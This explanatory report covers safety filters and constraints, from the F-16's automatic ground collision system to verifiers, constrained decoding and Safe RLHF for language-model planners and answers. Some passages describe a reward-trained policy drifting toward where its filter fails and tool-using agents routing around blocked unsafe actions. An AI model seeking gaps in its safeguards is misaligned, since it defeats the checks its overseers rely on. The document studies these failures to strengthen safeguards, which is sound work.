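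Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map. It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares this path with the highest ground nearby, which is the same kind of test that a backup controller uses. If the path would touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

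A fixed minimum altitude would not work as well, because the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive grows with the square of its speed. By a rough calculation, an aircraft pulling out of a 45-degree dive at 5 g loses about 170 metres at 150 metres per second and about 670 metres at 300 metres per second. A limit of 670 metres would interrupt slower pilots who were in no danger, and a limit of 170 metres would be too low for faster ones.

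In flight tests, the designers found that pilots didn't want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. They set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too late for most pilots to recover alone but early enough for the computer to do so. Pilots can override the system or switch it off.

#### Aircraft and pilots saved

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the figures at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher figures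 that December and announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system.

*In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn at 17,000 feet. About 24 seconds later, the aircraft was in a 55-degree dive at more than 600 knots. The instructor, flying separately, had called twice for the student to pull up and was making a third call when AGCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet.

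The late activation makes the count of saves more credible. If the system acted ten seconds before impact, many of the pilots might have recovered without it. It acts when they have less than a second left to react, so recovery without it is much less likely, although counting each save still requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened.

The system's effect on the number of accidents is harder to measure. The earlier figures amount to about 2.6 ground collisions a year, and the system has been credited with roughly one save a year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts crashes and the second counts crashes avoided, and because the fleet's size, missions and flying hours have changed. A proper comparison would need ground collisions per flight hour for similar aircraft with and without the system, but the Air Force had no reason to leave some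 pilots unprotected for an experiment.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from this type of accident. The count of saves can't confirm this estimate because it leaves out the collisions the system failed to prevent.

#### Unwanted activations

In development tests that ended in 2010, the system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18 per cent. The tests also don't measure how often the system would interrupt an ordinary mission, because the pilots were deliberately flying at the ground.

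Jaros quotes a pilot from a test squadron who counted three unwanted activations in 1,000 flying hours, or about one every 333 hours. This is an informal figure from one squadron. At the same rate, 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have 360 unwanted activations a year for about one aircraft saved. Most interventions would then be unnecessary, even though unwanted ones are rare, because real emergencies are even rarer.

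Soon after the system entered service, pilots also complained that it interrupted strafing runs, in which they dive to fire at ground targets. According to the test pilot, it activates if the aircraft is too slow and shallow, or too fast and steep, but not if the pilot flies the attack as prescribed. An intervention can therefore be correct by the system's rule even when the pilot doesn't want it.

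#### When the system is unavailable

A filter can't prevent an accident if it is switched off. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2022 crash in Louisiana describes an F-16 flying low and slowly to inspect a light aircraft. The pilot had extended the flaps manually, a setting in which Auto GCAS doesn't work. While trying to retract them, the pilot flipped a nearby switch by mistake, and the F-16 shuddered. The pilot wrongly concluded that it was out of control and ejected, and the aircraft, worth about $27 million, crashed.

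The board named the mistaken ejection as the cause, so the accident wasn't a malfunction of Auto GCAS, and the system might not have been able to save the aircraft. But the accident revealed a gap in the system's coverage. Investigators also had to work without data from the main crash recorder, which had stored nothing from the flight because of an unknown fault. They instead used data from the ejection seat's recorder and video from the other F-16 in the formation.

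An F-16 that crashed in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system were among the systems that failed within the next 30 seconds. A proof that a backup manoeuvre is safe usually assumes that the backup system is working. If that system shares a power supply or sensors with the rest of the machine, one fault can disable both.

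#### Why the record may not apply elsewhere

Auto GCAS operates in unusually favourable conditions for a filter. The ground doesn't move, the terrain is mapped in advance, and engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls. The designers started with aircraft that already had digital flight computers, because they could add the system to them as software.

Avoiding other aircraft is harder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, pulling up could cause a collision, so the equivalent system for mid-air collisions can choose from nine recovery manoeuvres. The aircraft also have to exchange data and coordinate their manoeuvres. Engineers tend to install automatic safeguards where they have a good model, so the success of these safeguards may be weak evidence of how well they would work without one.

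The pilot also differs from a policy trained only for reward. Pilots want to avoid the ground and normally do so without help. A policy that earns more reward near the limit may trigger its filter thousands of times a day, and training may lead it to actions where the filter fails. The record of Auto GCAS is therefore good evidence that a filter can rescue a mostly safe operator from rare mistakes, but much weaker evidence that a filter can contain a system that repeatedly selects unsafe actions.

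The US military is nevertheless extending the system to more aircraft. It reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy is about to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler. If engineers record flight hours, activations and failures the same way for each aircraft type, they could compare how well the system works in aircraft that handle differently.

### Controllers that search within limits

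Companies have also deployed controllers that take limits into account while choosing actions. In 2022, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its MuZero program was compressing part of YouTube's video traffic. The program chooses how strongly to compress each frame to get the best picture quality within a target data rate. DeepMind reported that the program reduced data by an average of 4 per cent.

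The limit on video size is a real constraint, but exceeding it slightly only makes a file too large. Engineers can tolerate such errors while they improve the controller, which they couldn't do with an aircraft. The 4 per cent figure measures efficiency, not how often the controller exceeds its target. To compare its reliability with a filter's, engineers would need to know how many videos exceed the limit, as a share of the total, and by how much each one does.

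Google's data-centre cooling system, which DeepMind described in 2018, combines both approaches. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible changes to the cooling equipment would affect energy use. The system looks for the changes that would save the most energy within safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checks these changes against a separate set of constraints before carrying them out, and operators can take back control at any time.

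If such a data centre runs for years without overheating, engineers can't tell from that record alone whether the constrained search or the final check prevented it. They could find out by logging how often the local control system rejects an instruction. Frequent rejections would mean that the search was missing some of the limits, while no rejections could mean either that the search was reliable or that both sets of constraints left out the same danger.

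## Experiments with planners and language models

A planner produces a whole plan before anything moves, and a language model can finish an answer before anyone reads it. Software can therefore either inspect the complete result and repair any faults, or restrict the search so that a faulty result never appears. Repair seems to take less effort because most of the work is already done.

### Modifying a plan or making a new one

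*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) analysed whether modifying a plan is easier than making a new one. In its model, a state is a list of true facts. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The modification problem is to take an old plan and a number k, and find a new plan that keeps at least k of the old steps.

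In the worst case, modification can't be easier than planning. If the old plan is empty and k is zero, the two problems are the same. For planning problems that are already hard, the result holds even when the old plan nearly works, as it usually does in real repairs. A planner could start with no goals and add one at a time, modifying its plan after each addition. If every small modification were quick, planning from scratch would be quick too.

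Having to keep as much of the old plan as possible can even make an easy problem hard. In rough outline, Nebel and Koehler prove this with a logic puzzle in which each variable has two lamps, "true" and "false". All the lamps start on, and once a lamp is off, nothing can switch it back on. The old plan switches every lamp off and then unlocks a panel. The new goal is to use the panel to pass the puzzle's tests. For example, the test "x is true or y is false" passes if x's "true" lamp or y's "false" lamp is on.

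A planner starting from scratch unlocks the panel and leaves all the lamps on, so every test passes. A planner repairing the old plan has to keep it, but may delete one step per variable. The panel's locks force the tests to come at the end, and each variable needs at least one lit lamp. The planner can therefore keep exactly one lamp lit per variable, and it has to solve the puzzle to choose the right ones. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time for every puzzle. The result still holds when the old and new goals differ by a single fact.

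Nebel and Koehler also timed two planning programs, SPA and MRL. In the easiest block-stacking tests, SPA never took longer to reuse an old plan than to plan from scratch, but when the starting arrangements differed more, reuse could take more than five times as long. MRL always took longer to reuse a plan in its block-stacking tests, but it saved time on email tasks, where matching the old plan to the new problem was easier. Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only if the old steps have some value of their own, for example because other people have already made arrangements around them.

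### Repairing a planned drive

Automated driving is such a case, since a car that keeps changing its whole plan can confuse other drivers. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, repair a planned path that breaks a German traffic rule. The method works as follows:

1. A monitor finds the first moment at which the path breaks the rule.
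2. A logic solver picks a way to comply. For the safe-distance rule, the car could keep a larger gap or leave the lane.
3. The software finds the latest moment at which braking, accelerating or steering can still achieve this, and keeps the path up to that point.
4. It computes which positions and speeds the car could reach from there while obeying the rule, and finds a smooth path through them.
5. It checks the new path and uses it only if it complies.

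For the car approaching a wall, step 3 would find the last moment at which full braking could still prevent a crash. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the planned path breaks a stop-line rule after 3 seconds, and the repaired path leaves the planned one after 2.4 seconds. The method therefore repairs the plan by replacing its second part, which step 4 finds by searching among safe solutions.

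The table compares the method with two planners that replace the whole path. One solves an optimisation problem with the rules as constraints, and the other tries many candidate curves. The success rates come from 150 recorded traffic scenarios, and the times come from one example of each type of violation.

| Method | Distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
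| Repair | 98.5%; 127 ms | 98.9%; 88 ms | 75.0%; 193 ms |
| Replanning by optimisation | 97.7%; 1,708 ms | 69.7%; 699 ms | 33.3%; 2,401 ms |
| Replanning by sampling | 98.4%; 1,408 ms | 67.0%; 218 ms | 32.4%; 1,812 ms |

Repair was between 2.5 and 13 times as fast in these examples. It also succeeded more often, because of how the two full replanners search. The optimiser had to treat the area where two lanes cross as larger than it is, which often left no solution, and the sampling planner tried only a limited set of curves. Keeping part of the old path can't explain the difference, because a full replanner could keep the same part, so an ideal one would succeed whenever repair does.

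A fairer test used Lin and colleagues' own method but replaced the whole path. This took longer than repair for the distance and speed rules (179 milliseconds instead of 120) and for the stop line (115 instead of 91), but less time for the priority rule (117 instead of 181). When few compliant paths exist, it takes a long search to find the latest possible point at which to leave the original path. As Nebel and Koehler's analysis would suggest, keeping as much of the path as possible can take more time than it saves.

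In some of the failed cases, no compliant path existed. In others, the method's approximations led it to miss a compliant path or propose one that didn't comply. Lin and colleagues therefore say the car still needs a fail-safe manoeuvre. They also tested the method on a real Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop lines. The van stopped at the line for about 5 seconds instead of the required 3, because the sensor software slowed the computer. The test shows that the method can run on a real vehicle, but it doesn't measure how often the method would fail.

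### Checking a robot's finished plan

Language models can turn an instruction such as "put the salmon in the fridge" into a list of steps for a robot. Designers can write the safety rules in temporal logic, as they do for shields, and have a verifier check the finished plan against those rules.

*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that checks, in order, whether it can read the plan, whether each action's preconditions hold, whether the plan obeys the safety rules, and whether the plan reaches the goal. If the plan fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, for at most three rounds. The robot never carries out a rejected plan.

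The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 problems, which included stacking blocks and moving cargo by ferry.

| Training | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted after repair | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 |
| Examples of verified plans | 62.0% | 68.0% | 1.7 |
| Examples, then practice scored by the verifier | 74.0% | 77.5% | 1.5 |

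Repair added at most 6 percentage points, far less than training did. The best model still had no acceptable plan for 22.5 per cent of the problems. Having no acceptable plan is safe if the robot can simply do nothing, but a car in traffic usually can't.

The choice of training examples strongly affected how often a model's plans broke safety rules. Xu and colleagues first had an ordinary planner solve each problem without a safety rule. They then added a rule that the resulting plan broke, and kept the problem only if a safe alternative existed. When a smaller model trained on these problems alone, 0.8 per cent of its plans that reached the goal broke a rule. The share was 5.4 per cent when the rule made no difference in half of the training problems, and 80 per cent when the training plans had no safety rules at all. Unsafe plans were therefore useful for choosing the training problems,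 although the model trained only on safe plans.

A low rate of safety violations can be misleading. When Xu and colleagues gave the problems to GPT-5.6 Sol without special training, only 0.5 per cent of its plans counted as safety violations. But 73 per cent failed the precondition check, so the verifier never tested them for safety.

An accepted plan can also fail in the physical world. In 30 trials with a robot arm that stacked blocks, the verifier accepted 19 plans from the better-trained model. The rules covered the order of the steps but not the precision of the arm. The arm completed 14 of the accepted plans and failed on the other 5, because it placed a block inaccurately or the stack was out of reach.

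### Allowing only compliant steps

Software can instead enforce the rules while the language model is writing. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues convert the rules into an automaton that checks each step as the model proposes it. Suppose the model would send a drone to landmark A with probability 0.75, to B with probability 0.19 and to D with probability 0.04, but the rules forbid visiting A before B. Action masking then removes A and raises the probabilities of B and D to 0.76 and 0.16.

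A mask removes steps after which no compliant plan is possible, but it doesn't consider how good the remaining plans are. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, therefore also look ahead. Their system gives each possible continuation a weight proportional to

P(continuation) × P(the finished plan obeys the rules | continuation).

The language model supplies the first probability, and a simpler statistical model estimates the second. A continuation that can't lead to a compliant plan gets a weight of exactly zero, so errors in the estimate can affect the plan's quality but not whether it obeys the rules.

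The rules cover both the format of the text and the order of the actions. For a typical task, a single automaton for both would have 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use one automaton for the text and another for whole actions, which together have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes.

Llama 3 8B, a small model, was tested on 342 simulated household tasks. A plan counts as "executed" if it ran to the end without an error.

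| Method | Goal reached | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Format rules only | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| All rules, mask without look-ahead | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| All rules, with look-ahead | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| All rules, search without a language model | 83.8% | 93.1% |

With only the format rules, the model wrote short plans that ran without errors but achieved nothing, so a high execution rate alone is weak evidence that the plans are good. The last row shows that the rules accounted for most of the success, since a simple search that used them without a language model reached the goal more often than the masked model.

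In a separate test with 100 household tasks, every plan ran to the end, but only 47 per cent reached the full goal. On a third benchmark, BEHAVIOR, the rules were too strict and rejected 17 per cent of the correct reference plans. When the rules leave no possible plan, the system goes back to enforcing only the format, so the guarantee about preconditions and ordering no longer applies. A designer who needed that guarantee in every case would have the robot refuse the task instead.

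Yidou-Weng and colleagues also ran three tasks 20 times each on a real robot arm. All 60 plans obeyed the rules, and the arm completed 51 of them. Without the rules, the same language model wrote 3 valid plans. The guarantee covers the scene as the robot perceives it, so a plan can obey every rule and still fail because the robot mistook a closed container for an open one. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) addresses a related case, in which the robot must explore to find out which actions are possible.

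These experiments used different tasks and rules, so they don't show whether checking or constraining works better. If both methods use the same correct rules, they accept the same plans. Constrained generation avoids repeated attempts, while checking leaves a record of each rejected plan and why it was rejected.

### Wrongly translated rules

Both approaches fail if the rules are wrong. People usually state rules in ordinary language, and a language model often translates them into logic. Small differences can change the meaning. "Don't enter the kitchen before the bathroom" could become

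¬kitchen U bathroom or ¬kitchen W bathroom.

The operators U ("until") and W ("weak until") can both forbid the kitchen until the robot has been in the bathroom. But U also requires the robot to enter the bathroom eventually, while W lets it avoid both rooms. A verifier given U by mistake would therefore reject a harmless plan that uses neither room.

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, measured the effect of such errors. Their system checks each action GPT-4 proposes and explains any violation so the model can choose again. They tested it on simulated household tasks with up to five rules. The table gives the percentage of runs that obeyed every rule and the percentage that completed the task.

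| Method | Moving between rooms: safe | Completed | Handling objects: safe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules given to GPT-4 in English | 56 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| Checker with machine-translated rules | 84 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| Checker with rules that experts had verified | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

Translation errors accounted for all the remaining violations and most of the lost performance. The experts only had to verify and correct the formulas, which is easier than writing them from scratch. GPT-4 is now old, but a newer model's translations would still need some independent check.

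More recent studies also find that translations often look correct but are wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a standard planning language had the correct meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems when it had no examples to follow. One incorrect formula required an output the instant a system entered a certain mode, although the original requirement did not. *LTLGuard* (2026) found that small models wrote grammatically valid formulas more often than correct ones, so a grammar check misses many errors.

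Wu and colleagues reduce such errors by voting. Their system rewords each command 20 times, produces 10 formulas from each version, groups logically equivalent formulas and uses the largest group. If each translation were independently right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 5 would be right about 68 per cent of the time, and among 101 about 98 per cent. But translations from the same model aren't independent. If the command is ambiguous, most of them may share a misreading, which would then win the vote.

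A rule that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strict. An overly strict rule causes visible problems, such as rejected plans or unfinished tasks, but neither a checker nor a mask blocks the plans that a weak rule wrongly allows.

Correct rules for single actions may also be insufficient. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled customer transactions with software tools. When 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. This resembles the pattern Yudkowsky predicts for blocked optimisers. The result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say others need to replicate it.

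### Training and correcting a language model's answers

No one has written a complete set of logical rules for harmless answers, so developers train models to judge harm. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known way to use such a judge in training. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the language model learns to write the kind they prefer.

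As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, Safe RLHF trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. The language model then learns to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. Like other constrained methods, Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to do this.

Aligner, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a second language model to rewrite the first model's answers, using examples of questions, original answers and improved answers. Developers can add this corrector to a model they can't retrain, and they can log both versions of an answer to see what changed. Safe RLHF changes the original model, so there is no uncorrected answer to log. But Aligner's corrector doesn't have to satisfy a logical rule, as a shield's replacement action does, so its output can still be harmful. It may also make a good answer worse.

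#### Newer ways to enforce the budget

Several successors to Safe RLHF change how the budget works. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF needs a lot of memory and computing power because it trains three models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without first training a reward model.

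*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can work if it applies only to cost above the budget and is large enough, so the designer doesn't need to know the multiplier's exact value. In the two-machine example, the correct price was 3.6 per kilowatt. A fixed price of 5 on every kilowatt would make the machines draw only about 1.2 kilowatts, well below the limit of 2. If the same price applied only to power above that limit, the controller would choose (0.2, 1.8), the best safe action.

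*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) enforces the budget while the model generates answers, without retraining it. The method, LARA, uses a small set of examples to choose λ. It then gives each answer y to a question x the score

r(x, y) − λc(x, y),

where r is the reward and c the cost. Any method that picks among possible answers can use this score. Suppose a model writes three answers with rewards of 8, 6 and 3 and costs of 3, 0.5 and −1. With λ = 0, the first wins. With λ = 1, the scores are 5, 5.5 and 4, so the second wins. With λ = 3, they are −1, 4.5 and 6, and the third wins.

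With LARA, developers can make a deployed model more cautious by changing one number, and can record the costs of the answers it didn't choose. But the score only ranks the available answers, so if all of them are harmful, LARA still picks one unless the developers add a separate rule for refusing. *Meta-Ctrl* gives a stronger guarantee, since it gives forbidden continuations a probability of zero.

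### Why a learned judge gives weaker guarantees

The safe set for the car and the wall comes from an equation. Engineers can measure how well the brakes work, allow for wear and prove that the car can stop from every state in the set. There is no such equation for the true cost of an answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes this cost as an unknown function that the cost model has to estimate from human comparisons.

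The usual model of these comparisons assumes that people judge answer A to be more harmful than answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(c(A) − c(B)))).

If A's cost is 2 higher than B's, for example, about 88 per cent of judgements will rate A as more harmful. But adding 10 to every cost leaves the differences unchanged, so comparisons can show which answer is more harmful but not whether either is safe. To set the safety limit, developers need other information, such as labels marking individual answers as safe or unsafe.

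The budget also usually applies to the expected, or average, cost across answers. Ideally, every answer would have a cost below the limit, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks. Costs can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a budget of zero.

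It is also much harder to establish an upper limit on the judge's errors. Engineers can test brakes across the range of speeds and loads the car will meet. Llama 3 generates each piece of text from about 128,000 possibilities, so 100 pieces can form more than 10⁵⁰⁰ different sequences. Tests can estimate how often the judge is wrong on typical answers, but they cannot determine its largest error across all possible answers.

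Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes those rare errors more likely to reach users. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful but gets a low cost and an unusually high reward. If the model writes a single answer, users see such an answer 0.1 per cent of the time. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, this rises to about 9.5 per cent, and with 1,000 answers to about 63 per cent. Cost critics in robot training have the same weakness, but a language model has far more options to choose from.

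Newer algorithms can inherit errors from the older models used to judge their outputs. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests its training method with the cost model released with Safe RLHF. This test can show whether the method meets the budget according to that model, but developers would need people or an independently trained judge to examine the answers for harms the model misses.
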